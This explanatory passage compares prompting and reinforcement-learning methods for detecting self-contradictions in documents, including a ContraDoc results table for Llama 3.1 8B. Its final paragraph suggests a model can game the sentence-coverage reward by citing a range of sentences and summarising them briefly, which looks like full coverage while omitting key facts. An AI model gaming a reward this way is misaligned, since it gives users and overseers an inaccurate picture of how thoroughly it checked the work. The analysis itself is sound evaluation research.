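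The whole procedure improved on GPT-3.5's direct answers by 4.8 F1 points for the rarer circumstances and 7.4 for the common ones. These gains don't show how much the check contributed, because the procedure also changed what the model saw when it chose the label. The advantage didn't hold on the smaller sample used for DeepSeek-R1, where the direct prompt averaged 0.73 and the three-stage procedure 0.67, although the researchers seem to have calculated F1 differently there.

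Checking sentences one at a time can also discard context. "Stopped treatment" in the patient file does not name a disease, so a checker given only those words might remove them as irrelevant to tuberculosis.

A second model can instead check a claimed contradiction. *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build training data. One model planted a contradiction in a document, and a checker received the altered document, the conflicting lines and an explanation of the conflict. Checking those lines was easier than searching the whole document. The plot-hole benchmark screened its planted errors in a similar way. But even if a check confirms that notes 2 and 3 conflict, the hospital still has to decide which one to believe.

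### Training a model to cover the whole document

Chen and colleagues used these documents to address another problem: a model may reason about different sentences each time it reads the same text, and so reach different answers. They first train the model on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They then give it new documents and reward it for correct answers, for using the required format, and for the share of the document's sentences that its trace cites.

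The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ContraDoc, a benchmark of documents that may contradict themselves. To get credit for detecting a contradiction, the model also had to identify a sentence involved in it. Consistency is the share of documents on which two runs were both right or both wrong.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Sentences cited | Average words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
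| Direct answer | 48.1% | not listed | not listed | 12 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 38.5% | 59.6% | not listed | 328 |
| Trained on worked traces | 44.9% | 73.4% | 24.5% | 470 |
| Practice with rewards for accuracy and format | 49.6% | 75.7% | 24.9% | 486 |
| Practice with the coverage reward added | 51.1% | 76.2% | 84.9% | 809 |

The full method was 3 points more accurate than a direct answer, and 5 points more accurate for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper emphasises the larger rise from 38.5% to 51.1%, but that is measured from step-by-step prompting, which had lowered accuracy by almost 10 points.

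Accuracy alone does not show everything that reasoning changed. On the simpler question of whether a document contained any contradiction, Llama caught only 18% of the flawed documents when it answered directly. Step-by-step prompting raised this to 70%, but it also produced so many false alarms that overall accuracy stayed at 52%. The full method caught 68% and reached 63% accuracy, so training mostly reduced the false alarms.

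The coverage reward seems to have helped only a little. It more than tripled the share of sentences cited and made the traces two-thirds longer, but added only 1.5 points of accuracy and half a point of consistency. One reason may be that the model can earn the reward by citing a range of sentences and summarizing them briefly. For the patient file, "Notes 1–3 describe a patient with suspected tuberculosis" would count as complete coverage, even though it leaves out the culture result.
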